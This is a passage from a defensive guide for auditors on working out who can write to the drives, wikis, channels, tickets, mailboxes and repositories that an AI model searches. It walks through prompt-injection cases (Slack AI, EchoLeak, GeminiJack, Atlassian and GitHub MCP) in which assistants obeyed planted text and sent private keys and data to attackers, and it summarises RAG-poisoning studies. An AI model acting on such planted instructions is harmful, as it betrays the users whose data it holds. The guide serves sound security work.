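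In the test, a user kept an API key in a private channel with no other members. A second user, playing the attacker, never had access to that channel but created a public one, remained its only member and posted a planted instruction there. When the first user asked Slack AI for the key, the search brought both messages into the context. Slack AI replied with an error message and a link for signing in again. The link's address contained the key, so clicking it would send the key to the attacker's server.

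The user had little chance of noticing because the answer cited only the user's own private channel, and the attacker's message was not on the first page of search results. In a second demonstration, the user asked for a summary of a manager's messages and received a phishing link. This time Slack AI cited the attacker's channel, and PromptArmor concluded that the citations were somewhat random. An auditor therefore can't rely on an assistant's citations to show whose text it used.

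The private channel's writer set contained only the user, so the channel would have passed the test. The public channels' writer set contained every workspace member who could post in one. Slack AI searched both together, so by the union rule any of those members could influence an answer about the user's private notes. Leaving public channels would not have helped the user, because Slack AI searched them whether or not the user was a member.

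PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August and sent videos the next day. On 19 August Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It said that the information in the first video was in a public channel, that all members can search such channels whether or not they have joined, and that "This is intended behavior." Slack was right that everyone was allowed to read the message, but any member could also use a public channel to put text into everyone else's results. Willison (2024), in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, took the reply as a sign that Slack did not yet understand the nature or severity of the problem.

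PromptArmor published its findings on 20 August, and Slack deployed a patch the same day. In a statement on 21 August, Slack (2024) said that someone with an existing account in the same workspace could have phished users for certain data "under very limited and specific circumstances", and that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* noted that Slack did not name PromptArmor or directly confirm that the patch dealt with its report, although the dates match.

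Slack's statement doesn't describe what the patch changed. The patch might block dangerous links without narrowing the search, in which case the same people could still write to the source. A customer could check with the unusual-phrase test by posting the phrase in a public channel and asking the assistant about it from the account of someone who hasn't joined that channel.

More people became able to write to Slack AI's sources on 14 August, the day of PromptArmor's report, when Slack AI began drawing on files from channels and direct messages as well. Employees upload PDFs they have downloaded from the web, and the person who wrote such a PDF needs no account in the workspace. PromptArmor thought an attack through a file was highly likely to work, but it had finished testing before the change. SC Media asked Salesforce about the risk and received no answer. Administrators could restrict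 the feature, but a customer's register of sources would have needed a new entry, on a date the vendor chose, for Slack files that could contain text by anyone.

### Labels for tools, containers and items

The auditor must decide how much material each writer set covers. Costa and colleagues allow one label for everything a tool returns, one for each field in the result, or anything in between. Coarse labels are quicker to assign, but they flag too much.

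If 300 of the shared drive's 40,000 files are in the customer's folder, a label for the whole drive includes the customer's staff, although they can write to less than 1% of the files. Labels for each folder can omit a supplier who once received an editing link to one private file. Labels for each file would include the supplier, but someone would have to update them whenever sharing settings changed.

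| One label for each | Flags too much when | Misses a writer when |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | One open folder sets the label for every file | The auditor goes by a typical folder |
| Container | Outsiders can write to only a few of its items | A file has its own sharing link |
| Item | Outsiders can fill in only one part of it | Someone pasted in text from elsewhere |
| Field | Its contents come from a fixed list | The auditor takes an open field for an internal one |

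The last row applies to sources such as tickets, where a customer writes the description but only staff can set the priority. If the priority can only be "low", "medium" or "high", even a dishonest employee has little room to plant text there. The customer may be able to put a whole sentence in a display name, though that field looks just as harmless.

A single label for a container covers every writer if it includes everyone who can write to anything inside. It omits writers when the auditor doesn't know about an exception to the container's default permissions, or labels the container by those defaults alone.

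For chat, the right level also depends on whether the search has happened yet. Before a search, any member of a channel could have written the message that the assistant will find, so the register needs to count all of them as possible writers. After the search, the assistant has one particular message, which in many chat products only its author can edit. An investigator looking into a bad answer needs to know who could have written that message, and in PromptArmor's first demonstration the missing citation hid this.

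### Writer classes

The register records only the writer class because full writer sets are too long for a readable table and change every time someone joins the company.

| Class | Who can write | What the company controls |
|---|---|---|
| Requester only | The person asking | That person's account |
| Named colleagues | Employees on a list | The list and their accounts |
| Whole organisation | Anyone with an employee account | Who has an account |
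| Named outsiders | Identified people elsewhere | Whether to go on sharing with them |
| Anyone | People the company can't list | Filters on incoming material |

The order runs from inside the company outwards, so a folder with two outside editors ranks above a wiki with 2,000 inside ones. The company has more control over its employees, although 2,000 people have more opportunities to make a mistake than two. It can close an employee's account, require a second sign-in step and review what the employee did. It can't do this with a customer's staff, and can't tell whether one of them has lost a password. Where numbers matter, the auditor can put them in the evidence column, since "named colleagues" covers both a pair of deputies and a mailing list of 400.

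The union rule also applies to classes, so a combined text gets the widest class among its parts. For example, an answer based on private notes, a team plan and an outside email gets the class "anyone".

Read literally, the definition would leave almost no sources in the class "requester only", because IT administrators can often change any file in the company, and some of the vendor's engineers may be able to as well. Listing these people in every row would make the column useless. It is sensible to name them once at the top of the register and leave them out of the rows. The register then does not cover attacks by administrators, and its readers should know that.

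### Whether colleagues should count

Sources that colleagues can write to are worth flagging because colleagues' text can mislead an assistant in several ways. Many people would object that a company already trusts its employees with customers, money and keys to the building. They would also object that flagging every shared folder means flagging nearly everything, so people will stop looking at flags. The first objection is weaker, but the second is right and is a good reason for having classes. An auditor with limited time should look at the rows marked "anyone" before those marked "named colleagues".

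RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, tested what a dishonest employee could do, using Microsoft 365 Copilot and an invented company. Alice, a regional manager, wrote a report showing rising sales. Eve, a saleswoman, shared a false report showing a collapse, and Bob, the sales director, asked Copilot how sales were going. Copilot presented both reports and linked to each, so Bob would probably have become suspicious, and the researchers counted the attack as a failure. The answer they print gives Alice's revenue figures under Eve's name, next to Eve's falling percentages, which may be Copilot's mistake or an error in the paper.

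Eve did better after adding instructions to the document. She could then get Copilot to use only her report or to leave out its citations. Models have become much better at resisting planted instructions since 2024, so that result may no longer hold. The failed attempt offers a more lasting lesson, because Alice's report protected Bob. If Eve had written about something nobody else had covered, Copilot would have had no second version to show.

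An insider can also avoid a contradiction by editing the true document. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, studied someone with valid credentials who changes one number in a genuine government text, such as raising a $15,000 tax deduction to $15,500. Checks on the document's origin find nothing wrong, since an authorised person made the edit. Many defences against planted text compare passages by their embeddings (the lists of numbers used in search). Those hardly change either. If a passage has n tokens, the edit alters t of them, and the software averages over all the tokens, then Patil's bound is

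change in embedding ≤ (t/n) · B

where B is the largest change in any one token's representation. The size of the new number doesn't appear in the formula. When Patil changed a deduction from $22,500 to $72,500, the two embeddings had a similarity of 0.9998, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. A fairly strict detection threshold caught none of 174 such edits with either of two embedding models.

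The proof is less solid than the measurements because it assumes that changing one token doesn't change the others' representations, whereas in modern embedding models each token affects its neighbours. Patil also designed both the attacks and the rival defence, which compares the numbers and caught all 430 edits in a test on US tax documents. Still, the main finding is easy to believe, because software that judges what a passage is about will detect little difference between two versions of the same paragraph. To find such an edit, someone has to compare the figures or look at the page's history. The writer set shows how many people could have made it.

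Honest employees can lose control of their accounts, and whoever takes over an account can write to every source that the employee could. If each account has a probability p of being taken over in a year, the chance that at least one of n accounts is taken over is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, a value invented for illustration, the chance is about 0.5% for a folder with five editors and 86% for a wiki with 2,000. The second figure is only a rough guide because thefts come in clusters, as when one phishing email fools a dozen people. Still, a wiki can be a likely place for an intruder's text even if every employee is reliable.

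Finally, colleagues leave documents out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official advice or rules had changed, in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They gave models a document that had once been correct, and counted an answer as spoiled only if the model had been right without it. Adding one outdated document spoiled 74 of GPT-5.5's 83 correct medical answers. Two smaller open models had 30% and 37% of their correct answers spoiled when the prompt did not tell them to trust the document, and 66% and 75% when it did.

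Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with a current date from either before or after the advice changed, and the date made only a little difference to the answers. When the prompt stated when the advice had stopped applying, the larger models switched correctly in at least 47 of 50 cases. A coworker who wrote an accurate refund page in 2023 and then moved to another department can therefore mislead an assistant today, however honest they are.

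### How much planted text it takes

Experiments with planted documents suggest that a few people can do a lot of harm to a large collection. The best-known early work is *PoisonedRAG*, which Zou and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2025. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that *PoisonedRAG* could change the answer more than 90% of the time by planting five documents for each target question. Mohanty and colleagues reused those documents in a collection of 2.68 million passages, where five passages are about one in every 536,000, and got the planted answer 79% of the time.

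That proportion hardly matters, because the search software gives the model only the best matches, often about five, so five passages written to match a question can fill every place. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval of 50 passages per question, which left plenty of room for genuine ones, but five planted passages still produced the wrong answer 64% to 87% of the time. The tests used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model by now. The paper's filter reduced the rates to between 3% and 14%.

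In a newer study, *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) planted a single document of at most 100 words for each question and tested eight models. They compared five types of document on three sets of 100 questions, all of which the system had answered correctly before the document was planted. For GPT-5.5, the planted answer appeared between 29% and 91% of the time, depending on the question set and the type of document. Averaged over the question sets, success rates for the five types ranged from 55% to 84% on the cheaper models and from 43% to 65% on the models they call frontier. Better models therefore help, though less than they do against planted instructions.

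| Experiment | Planted texts per question | Answers containing the planted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Mohanty and colleagues | 5 | 79% |
| Bin Munir and colleagues | 5 | 64–87% |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 1 | 40–99% |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 1 | 29–91% |

These figures are too high as estimates of how often people would be misled. Researchers usually count a success when the false answer appears anywhere in the response, even if the model mentions it only to reject it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) rescored one such experiment on a small Llama model. With one planted passage, 60 of 100 answers contained the false claim, but a second model judged that only 35 endorsed it and was unsure about nine. Some answers also contain the false claim by coincidence. On the same questions with no planted text, adding a caution to the prompt reduced the number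 of answers containing the claim by 13, so at least 13 must have contained it before the caution was added.

Real search software can also hinder planted documents, because it splits text into passages, or chunks, and often uses a second model, called a reranker, to reorder the results. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a planted document's match with the question remains in its best chunk. With small chunks, documents made with three published methods kept a median of only 30% to 34%, well below the roughly 70% a chunk needed to get past the reranker. Documents that Nie and colleagues wrote to withstand splitting kept about 81%. A 100-word text may also fit in a single chunk, in which case splitting would have little effect.

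Most of these experiments use general-knowledge questions, which a model can partly answer from its training. It can't do that for a company's refund limit, so it might be more likely to repeat a false figure. But a company may have several documents that give the right limit, as Alice's report did for Bob. The attackers in these tests also know the question in advance, which would be hard for a stranger but easy for someone in the sales team. The experiments don't reliably show how often an attack would succeed against an office assistant, but they do show that one short document is sometimes enough, so a writer set with three members is not safe just because it is small.

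### Indexes that keep no record of writers

The search index from which the assistant retrieves passages often doesn't record each passage's writer set, so an auditor can't look it up there. Mohanty and colleagues point out that FAISS, a widely used library for searching embeddings, doesn't track who owns a document or who may write one, so the software around it has to. If the developers stored only the text and its embedding, the auditor can't tell from the index whether a paragraph came from the private notes or a customer's PDF.

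The auditor can usually trace a passage to its original file and check the permissions, as long as the file still exists. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found that a deleted document could still affect Copilot's answers. A deleted file may have no sharing page to check, so the auditor has to mark the writer class of its remaining passages as unknown and treat it as "anyone" until the software rebuilds the index.

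Developers can avoid this by saving the writer class with each passage when they add it to the index. The saved class goes out of date if someone later shares the file more widely, so the software has to refresh permissions as well as text. Anyone who holds the credential that loads passages into the index can also add one directly, without appearing in the permissions of any drive or wiki, so the auditor should include those people in the index's row.

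## Finding the writers of drives, wikis, channels, tickets and mailboxes

Most products record who has access to each store. A shared folder has a sharing list, a wiki space has a permissions page, and a chat channel has a member list. Auditors should start with these records, but vendors designed them mainly to show who can open something. A sharing list may also show a group without listing its members.

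It helps to look for four kinds of writer. For a source s,

W(s) = E(s) ∪ C(s) ∪ D(s) ∪ P(s)

where E(s) is everyone who can edit, C(s) is everyone who can comment or suggest changes, D(s) is everyone who can deliver text from outside, and P(s) is everyone whose text a program copies in. A sharing list usually covers the first two. The auditor has to look elsewhere for the others.

### Shared drives

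Google Drive keeps a permission list for every file and folder, which people can read in the sharing window and programs can request through the Drive API. Each entry has a type and a role. The type is a single user, a group, a domain (usually everyone in one organisation) or anyone, so it largely determines the writer class. A domain entry can cover fewer people than it seems to, because companies can define smaller audiences, such as a department.

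Each person's role determines whether they can write. According to Google's *Roles and permissions*, a reader can only view a file, a commenter can add comments, and a writer can edit it. Someone with the writer role on a folder can also add files. Files in a "shared drive" belong to the drive rather than to one person. New members become content managers by default and can add and manage files, so the auditor should expect a shared drive with 60 members to have about 60 writers.

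Roles pass down from a folder to everything inside it, including files that someone adds later. A person can also have a higher role on one file than on its folder. Google notes that they keep the higher role on the file even after someone reduces their access to the folder. For a user u and a file f, the rule is:

role(u, f) = the highest role that u has on f or on any folder above it

Suppose 12 people in the sales team can edit a contracts folder, and a customer's lawyer can edit one contract in it. The folder's permission list shows 12 writers, but that contract has 13. To find people like the lawyer, the auditor requests the permission list for each file and looks for roles marked as not inherited. A short script can do this for a whole drive.

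Folders with limited access are the exception to inheritance. Google's *Manage folders with limited and expansive access* explains that only the folder's owner or manager and people added to it directly can open it. Pima Community College's *Google Drive Sharing Permissions Changes* (2025) dates the current rules to 22 September 2025. Before then, a file could have fewer writers than its folder, and some older files may still have fewer. An auditor who assumes that everyone who can write to a folder can also write to its files might count a few people who can't, but that is safer than missing someone who can.

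The auditor replaces each group on the list with its members, then does the same for any group among them, until only individual accounts remain. A group called "sales", for example, might contain another called "regional partners", which contains 40 distributors.

Membership can also change without anyone editing the folder's sharing settings. Adding someone to a Google Group gives them access to everything shared with that group. If an employee shares a folder with a Google Chat space, people who join the space later get access too. The auditor should note the group or space in the register and check its member list as well as the folder's.

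Links make writers harder to count. Microsoft describes three types for files in OneDrive and SharePoint. If a link allows editing, its type determines the class:

| Link type | Who can use it | Writer class |
|---|---|---|
| Specific people | The people the sender names, after signing in | Named colleagues or named outsiders |
| People in your organisation | Any employee who has the link | Whole organisation |
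| Anyone | Whoever has the link, without signing in | Anyone |

People can forward an "Anyone" link, and Microsoft warns that companies can't audit the access it gives. An employee may have sent the link to a single supplier, but the company can't list who has it now.

Sharing a link can also give a colleague's assistant access to a new document. When an employee shares a file through a specific-people link, Copilot can retrieve it for the people named. An organisation link has the same effect if the employee sends it to individual colleagues by Outlook email or Teams chat, because Microsoft's software activates it automatically for up to 100 recipients. The colleague doesn't have to open the file. The register therefore needs a row for files that other people share with the requester, because a list of the company's official folders would miss them.

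People who can only comment count as writers if the assistant reads comments. The university staff guide *Share and Unshare Files and Folders in OneDrive*, from UTHSC, describes a "review mode" for Word files that lets people comment and suggest changes without editing. Some connectors may return only the body of a document, while others include the comments. The auditor can test this by putting an unusual phrase in a comment and asking the assistant about it.

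Most team folders fall in the class "named colleagues", and most folders for work with a customer fall in "named outsiders". A single "Anyone" link that allows editing moves a folder to "anyone".

### Wikis

A company wiki usually belongs in the "whole organisation" class. Atlassian describes Confluence, its wiki product, as "open by default", and administrators then restrict access. Confluence divides pages into spaces, and each space's settings have separate tabs for users, groups, guests and anonymous access. The auditor should read all four.

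The auditor can't tell from the groups tab who the members are, and the person who runs a space may not control its groups, so the auditor may have to ask a site administrator. Guests usually come from outside the company, and Atlassian's *What can guests see and do in Confluence?* shows that by default they can view content and add pages, comments and attachments. One guest from a supplier therefore changes a space's class to "named outsiders".

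An administrator can also open a space to people who haven't signed in. Atlassian's *Grant and remove access to Confluence spaces* recommends giving them view access only, but an administrator can grant other permissions. If the site allows anonymous access and an administrator has let anonymous visitors comment, the class is "anyone". A help site that the public can read but not change stays at "whole organisation".

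A Confluence page can have its own restrictions, which the pages below it may inherit. According to Atlassian, these restrictions can't give people access that the space denies them, so a page can have fewer writers than its space but not more. A file in Google Drive, by contrast, can have more writers than its folder. The auditor can grade the whole Confluence space first and later add a row for a page with fewer writers, such as a price list that only two people can edit.

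On Confluence's premium plan, administrators can use a tool to inspect one user's permissions on a page. Atlassian's *Explore Confluence permissions* explains that the tool shows whether the page, the space or the whole application allows or blocks that person. It can't list everyone who can edit a page, but the auditor can use it to check such a list. For example, the auditor can confirm that an employee who should not be able to edit the price list is blocked from doing so.

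### Chat channels

A private channel's member list is the main record of who can post there. For a public channel, the auditor has to include everyone who could join and post, as the Slack AI case showed.

The list may include people from other companies. Slack Connect lets up to 250 organisations share one channel, although nobody can add outsiders to a company's general channel. An invitation lets outsiders either post only or post and invite others, who can then join without the host company adding them. The company can still see who all the outsiders are, so the class remains "named outsiders", but the auditor should record which permission each one has. On Slack's Enterprise plan, administrators can limit whom outsiders may invite.

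Channels can have email addresses too, and people who post through them don't appear in the member list. By default, any member on a paid plan can create an address for a channel or direct message. Slack says anyone with the address can send email to the conversation. If several companies share a channel, each can create its own address, and every member sees what arrives. A partner's employee could therefore open the channel to outside mail without the host company doing anything.

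A stranger would need the channel's email address to post to it, but people forward emails, and the company has no list of everyone who has seen the address. A channel that accepts outside mail therefore belongs in the "anyone" class. In Microsoft Teams, the channel's settings can limit senders to team members or chosen domains, and the class should match that setting.

### Bots and sync jobs

Programs also write to channels, drives and wikis. A monitoring bot may post alerts, and a sync job may copy a customer's files into a shared drive. The permission record might show the program's account, but someone else may have written the text it posts. For example, Slack lets a company connect its support email address to a channel, where customers' emails appear. Customers write much of the text in that channel, even if every member is an employee.

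If a program copies text from a source t to a source s, everyone who can write to t can also write to s:

W(t) ⊆ W(s)

The auditor applies this rule from source to source until they find no new writers. Suppose anyone can email the support address, a bot posts each email to a channel, and a weekly job saves the channel's messages to the wiki. A stranger's text can then reach the wiki in three steps, even though the wiki's permissions page lists only employees. A bot that posts only "build passed" or "build failed" adds no writers except the people who can change its messages.

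### Mailboxes

Suppose a company saves replies from its website's contact form in a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet's sharing list shows only the two people in marketing who can open it, but anyone who visits the website can add a row by filling in the form. The form is an inbound channel, a way for people without edit rights to add text. Companies set up inbound channels so that strangers can contact them, so the writer class is "anyone" unless a setting narrows it, however few people can open the store.

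A mailbox is the most common case. In Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, mailbox permissions control who can open a mailbox, and separate delivery restrictions control who can send to it. *Configure message delivery restrictions for a mailbox in Exchange Online* gives "All senders" as the default. An administrator can accept mail only from chosen senders, or require senders to sign in, which blocks people outside the company. The auditor can check these restrictions with the Get-Mailbox command. If RequireSenderAuthenticationEnabled is true, the class of possible writers narrows to "whole organisation".

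The auditor needs both records because someone with full access to a mailbox can copy messages into it even when delivery restrictions stop them from sending messages to it. An assistant's tools may also have that access if they can move or save messages.

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email from outside could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. They called the flaw EchoLeak. According to their report, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Copilot retrieved material from the user's mailbox, OneDrive, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attacker who had no account at the company and couldn't query Copilot, but could email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about their work, it retrieved the email along with internal information and sent some of that information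 to the attacker's server. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

Microsoft completed a fix in May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. According to Reddy and Gujral, the patches reportedly included options to keep outside messages out of Copilot in certain contexts. A company that uses such an option could give its mailbox row a narrower class for Copilot, even though the mailbox still accepts mail from everyone. The auditor should first send a test message from outside and ask Copilot about it.

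### Calendars and documents from outside

Who can write to a calendar depends on whose invitations it accepts. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists three settings: add all invitations automatically, add only those from known senders, or add them only after the user responds by email. *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, a September 2026 help page from the scheduling company Calendly, gives known senders as the default.

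If the calendar accepts invitations only from known senders, the class is probably "named outsiders". Known senders are people in the user's organisation or contacts, or people the user has interacted with before, so answering a stranger's email once could make that stranger a known sender. If the calendar accepts invitations from everyone, the class is "anyone".

The narrower setting makes less difference if the assistant also reads mail, because the text of an invitation that Google Calendar doesn't add automatically still reaches the user by email. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reported a flaw, since fixed, in which instructions in an invitation's description could influence Google's Gemini assistant when the user asked about their schedule.

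Noma Security found a flaw, which it called GeminiJack, in Gemini Enterprise, Google's assistant for companies. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* quotes Noma's report as listing "a shared Google Doc, a calendar invitation, or an email" as places where an outsider could plant text. The text took effect when an employee searched for something ordinary, such as the company's budgets.

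An auditor could easily miss the document route. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* describes the attacker's file as "shared or externally contributed". If an outsider shares a document from their own drive, the sharing lists of the company's folders don't change. The outsider appears on the document's own sharing list, but an auditor who checks only the company's folders won't see that list. The row for files that other people share with the requester should therefore have the class "anyone", unless the company blocks files from outside.

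SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data* reported that sending the document, invitation or email was enough to exploit the flaw. Google has since fixed it. OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025), an entry in a public record of AI incidents, classifies it as a hazard because nobody had reported any harm.

### Support tickets and web forms

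For tickets, the auditor often has to combine settings from different pages. In Jira Service Management, Atlassian's product for support desks, each project's access is either Restricted or Open. Whether customers can create their own accounts is a separate setting for the whole site. Atlassian's *How to Manage Access to Jira Service Management Projects and Requests* notes that administrators can't limit account creation to particular projects. For a desk that serves customers, the two settings combine like this:

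| Project access | Customers can create accounts | Who can raise a ticket | Writer class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Yes or no | People the team has added | Named outsiders |
| Open | No | People who already have an account | Named outsiders |
| Open | Yes | Anyone who signs up or sends a request | Anyone |

An auditor who looks only at the project can't tell the last two rows apart. If an administrator turns on account creation for one public help desk, every other open project on the site also moves to the class "anyone".

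Two further settings can change the result. Atlassian's *Set up and manage help center access* describes one that lets people send requests through the web portal without logging in, though they have to give an email address. The other limits new customer accounts to chosen email domains, and the site then ignores requests emailed from other domains. "Named outsiders" is a reasonable class if the only allowed domain belongs to one customer, but almost anyone could get an address if the domain belongs to a free email provider.

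After raising a ticket, a customer can share it with other people, who can then post comments. In an open project, those people may not have been customers before. The ticket might therefore include comments from a contractor the support team has never dealt with, and an assistant that summarises the ticket may read them.

In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) demonstrated an attack through a support ticket. Acting as an outsider with no access to Atlassian's MCP server, they submitted a ticket containing planted instructions. A support engineer then processed the ticket with an assistant connected to the server. The assistant followed the instructions with the engineer's permissions and copied internal data into the ticket, where the outsider could read it.

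Waizel and colleagues also found many companies' service portals with a simple web search, so an attacker could easily find somewhere to submit a ticket. The researchers work for Cato Networks, which sells controls for AI tools, and their demonstration doesn't show how often real attackers try this.

The attacker may not need the portal. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) describes research by Zenity Labs on Cursor, an AI coding assistant. In the scenario, an attacker emails a company's support address, the email becomes a Jira ticket, and a developer later points Cursor at the ticket. Cursor then reads the attacker's text, even if the developer never looks at the support inbox.

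In a note to customers, Atlassian calls using such assistants with its products "a customer-elected action". It recommends giving the assistants as little access as possible, having people approve changes, and logging what the assistants do. These precautions can limit the damage from a planted ticket, but they don't reduce the number of people who can submit one.

### Public code repositories

GitHub, a service for storing and developing software, records who can change the code in a repository, a permission it calls push access. On a public repository, people without push access can still open issues (usually bug reports or requests), comment on them, and propose code changes through pull requests. A public repository with five developers might therefore have the class "named colleagues" for its code but "anyone" for its issues.

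For *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Invariant Labs planted instructions in an issue on a public repository. The repository's owner asked an assistant running Claude Opus 4 to look at the open issues. The assistant read the planted issue, then copied information from the owner's private repositories, including the owner's salary and plans to move abroad, into a public pull request. The application normally asked the user to approve each tool call, but Invariant Labs noted that many people choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

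In the Slack AI case, an auditor who checked only the private stores would have missed the attacker's text, which came from a public one.

Invariant Labs argued that GitHub couldn't solve the problem with changes to its server alone. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) added an option called Lockdown mode. In public repositories, it blocks issues and pull requests from people without push access and filters out their comments. Classmethod tried the option in August 2026, and its *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes the same rule.

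With Lockdown mode on, the auditor can narrow the class of writers for issues from "anyone" to people with push access. The auditor should still test every tool the assistant uses, because GitHub's announcement lists seven operations that apply the rule, and they don't include listing or searching issues. The issue used in the unusual-phrase test has to come from an account without push access. GitHub's server also removes hidden text from issues by default, but visible text from strangers gets through if Lockdown mode is off.

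Some jobs can't be done with the option on. GitHub lists sorting new issues and detecting spam among the reasons to turn it off, since an assistant can't sort the public's bug reports without reading them. Invariant Labs was therefore partly right, because a change to the server can keep strangers' text away from an assistant only if the assistant doesn't need to read that text for its job.

### A worked source register

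Larkfield is an invented company with 300 employees that sells bookkeeping software. One of its product managers uses an assistant that reads eight sources. Larkfield uses Google for files and mail, Atlassian for its wiki and tickets, Slack for chat and GitHub for code. Its auditor lists the IT administrators once, at the top of the register, and then fills in one row for each source:

| Source | Record consulted | Extra write routes | Writer class | Evidence |
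|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing notes, a single file | File's permission list | None found | Requester only | Product manager is the only entry; link sharing is off |
| Roadmap folder | Folder and file permission lists; group members | A Chat space with editing rights | Named colleagues | Group and space contain 23 people, all employees; no file has extra writers |
| Product wiki | Users, groups, guests and anonymous access tabs | Comments; a weekly digest from one channel | Whole organisation | All staff can edit; no guests; anonymous access is off; only employees can post in the digest's channel |
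| Channel shared with a reseller | Member list and outsiders' permissions | Channel email addresses; a build bot | Named outsiders | Six reseller employees can post but not invite; Larkfield blocks channel email; reseller says it has created no address; bot posts fixed messages |
| Files that others share with the product manager | Company's sharing settings | Any outside account can share a file | Anyone | Assistant found a test phrase in a file from an unrelated account |
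| Support tickets | Project access and site account settings | Support email, web portal, comments from people customers add | Anyone | Project is Open and account creation is on; an email from a new address became a ticket |
| Issues in a public repository | List of people with push access | Issues and comments from other GitHub users | Anyone | Lockdown mode is off; assistant found a test issue from an account without push access |
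| Mailbox | Delivery settings and list of delegates | Incoming mail | Anyone | Assistant quoted a test message from an unrelated account |

An auditor who relied on access lists alone would have produced a very different register. Only the product manager can open the mailbox, nine support agents can open the ticket queue, and five developers can push to the repository, so the auditor would have graded the mailbox "requester only" and the tickets and issues "named colleagues".

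The repository's code has no row in the register because Larkfield has enabled only the tool that reads issues. GitHub's server lets a company choose individual tools, so someone could later add the one that reads files. The register would then need a ninth row for the code, with the class "named colleagues".

The reseller's channel has the weakest evidence, because its class depends on the reseller's word that nobody there has created an email address, and an employee could create one tomorrow. A cautious auditor might choose "anyone" now. Larkfield's auditor keeps "named outsiders", records the date of the reseller's answer and plans to ask again in three months.

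The "anyone" rows were easier to prove. If one message from an unrelated account reaches the assistant, strangers can write to that source. A narrower class takes more work to prove, because a failed test rules out only one route. For the roadmap folder, the auditor had to expand the group and check the Chat space's members and every file's permissions.

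## Files and copies that carry someone else's words

Larkfield's auditor graded the product manager's pricing notes "requester only". But suppose the product manager pasted half of that file from a reseller's email and a competitor's website. The permission list is still correct, since nobody else can edit the notes, but when the assistant reads them, it also reads the reseller's and the competitor's words.

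No permission record can reveal this, because the outsiders never needed permission. The requester brought their text in.

### Custody and authorship

In a case like this, the auditor has to separate custody from authorship. Custody describes who holds an item, whether that person owns the file, uploaded it, or has it in their mailbox. Authorship describes who composed the text. The product manager has custody of a private note they typed and is also its author, but if they save a customer's PDF in the same folder, the customer is still the author of the PDF.

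The writer set is enough for a live wiki page but not for a one-off copy, which keeps the text as it was when the copy was made. If the product manager pastes a wiki page into a private file, later edits to the wiki don't affect the file, but anyone who could edit the page before it was copied may have written part of the file.

Let O(d) stand for everyone who could have written the text of item d before it reached its present place. The test for a single item is then:

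flag d for r if (W(d) ∪ O(d)) \ {r} ≠ ∅

For the pricing notes, W(d) contains only the product manager, but O(d) also contains the reseller and whoever writes the competitor's website, so the auditor flags the file.

Retelling is a borderline case. If the reseller quotes a price by phone and the product manager writes it down, the product manager composed the sentence and can reasonably be counted as its author. The price may be wrong, and the assistant will repeat it, but the reseller had no way to put exact wording or invisible text into the file. A model's summary of the reseller's email shouldn't get the same treatment, because instructions in the email could have changed the summary.

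### What the metadata shows

Metadata is the information that software keeps about an item, such as its owner, its dates and the name in its Author field. Most of it records custody. The details vary between products, but these are typical:

| Item | What the metadata usually shows | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded PDF | The requester owns the file; the Author field may hold a name | Anyone can type any name in the Author field |
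| Job applicant's CV | A recruiter or the hiring system uploaded it | The applicant wrote it |
| Forwarded email | A colleague sent it | Someone else may have written most of the message |
| Pasted web passage | The requester made the edit | The history looks the same as if the requester had typed it |
| Meeting transcript | The organiser owns it; each line has a speaker's name | Outsiders may have done most of the talking, and the software can confuse voices |
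| Document made from a template | The requester created it | Some of the text is older than the document, and other people wrote it |
| AI summary of an outsider's document | The requester or the assistant created it | The claims came from the outsider |
| Saved memory | The requester's account and a date | A web page or email may have supplied the content |

Windows can attach a hidden mark to a downloaded file to record that it came from the internet, and sometimes the address it came from. The mark would help an auditor, but it often disappears when someone copies the file to another system, such as a cloud drive.

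The company at least knows that an outsider wrote a CV. The uploader's name is misleading only if the auditor takes it to be the author's. Hidden text is a realistic concern because, as Willison (2026) remarks in *AI Worming through Word*, people already put white text on a white background in job applications.

Forwarded email is harder, because the metadata is accurate and the user trusts the sender. *Trident* (2026), which proposes a more secure design for AI agents, gives an example in which a manager, Jane, forwards a caterer's email and asks the user to deal with the requests in it. The mail server correctly records Jane as the sender. But an attacker who can change the caterer's text could add new bank details, and an unprotected agent might pay the wrong account.

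A flag on outside mail may be lost when the mail is forwarded. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that Microsoft's fix for one set of flaws in Outlook's Copilot works only if a company has enabled the external sender flag in Exchange Online. The caterer's email would have the flag when it reached Jane, but her forwarded copy would come from inside the company, so a flag that depends on the sender would presumably be missing.

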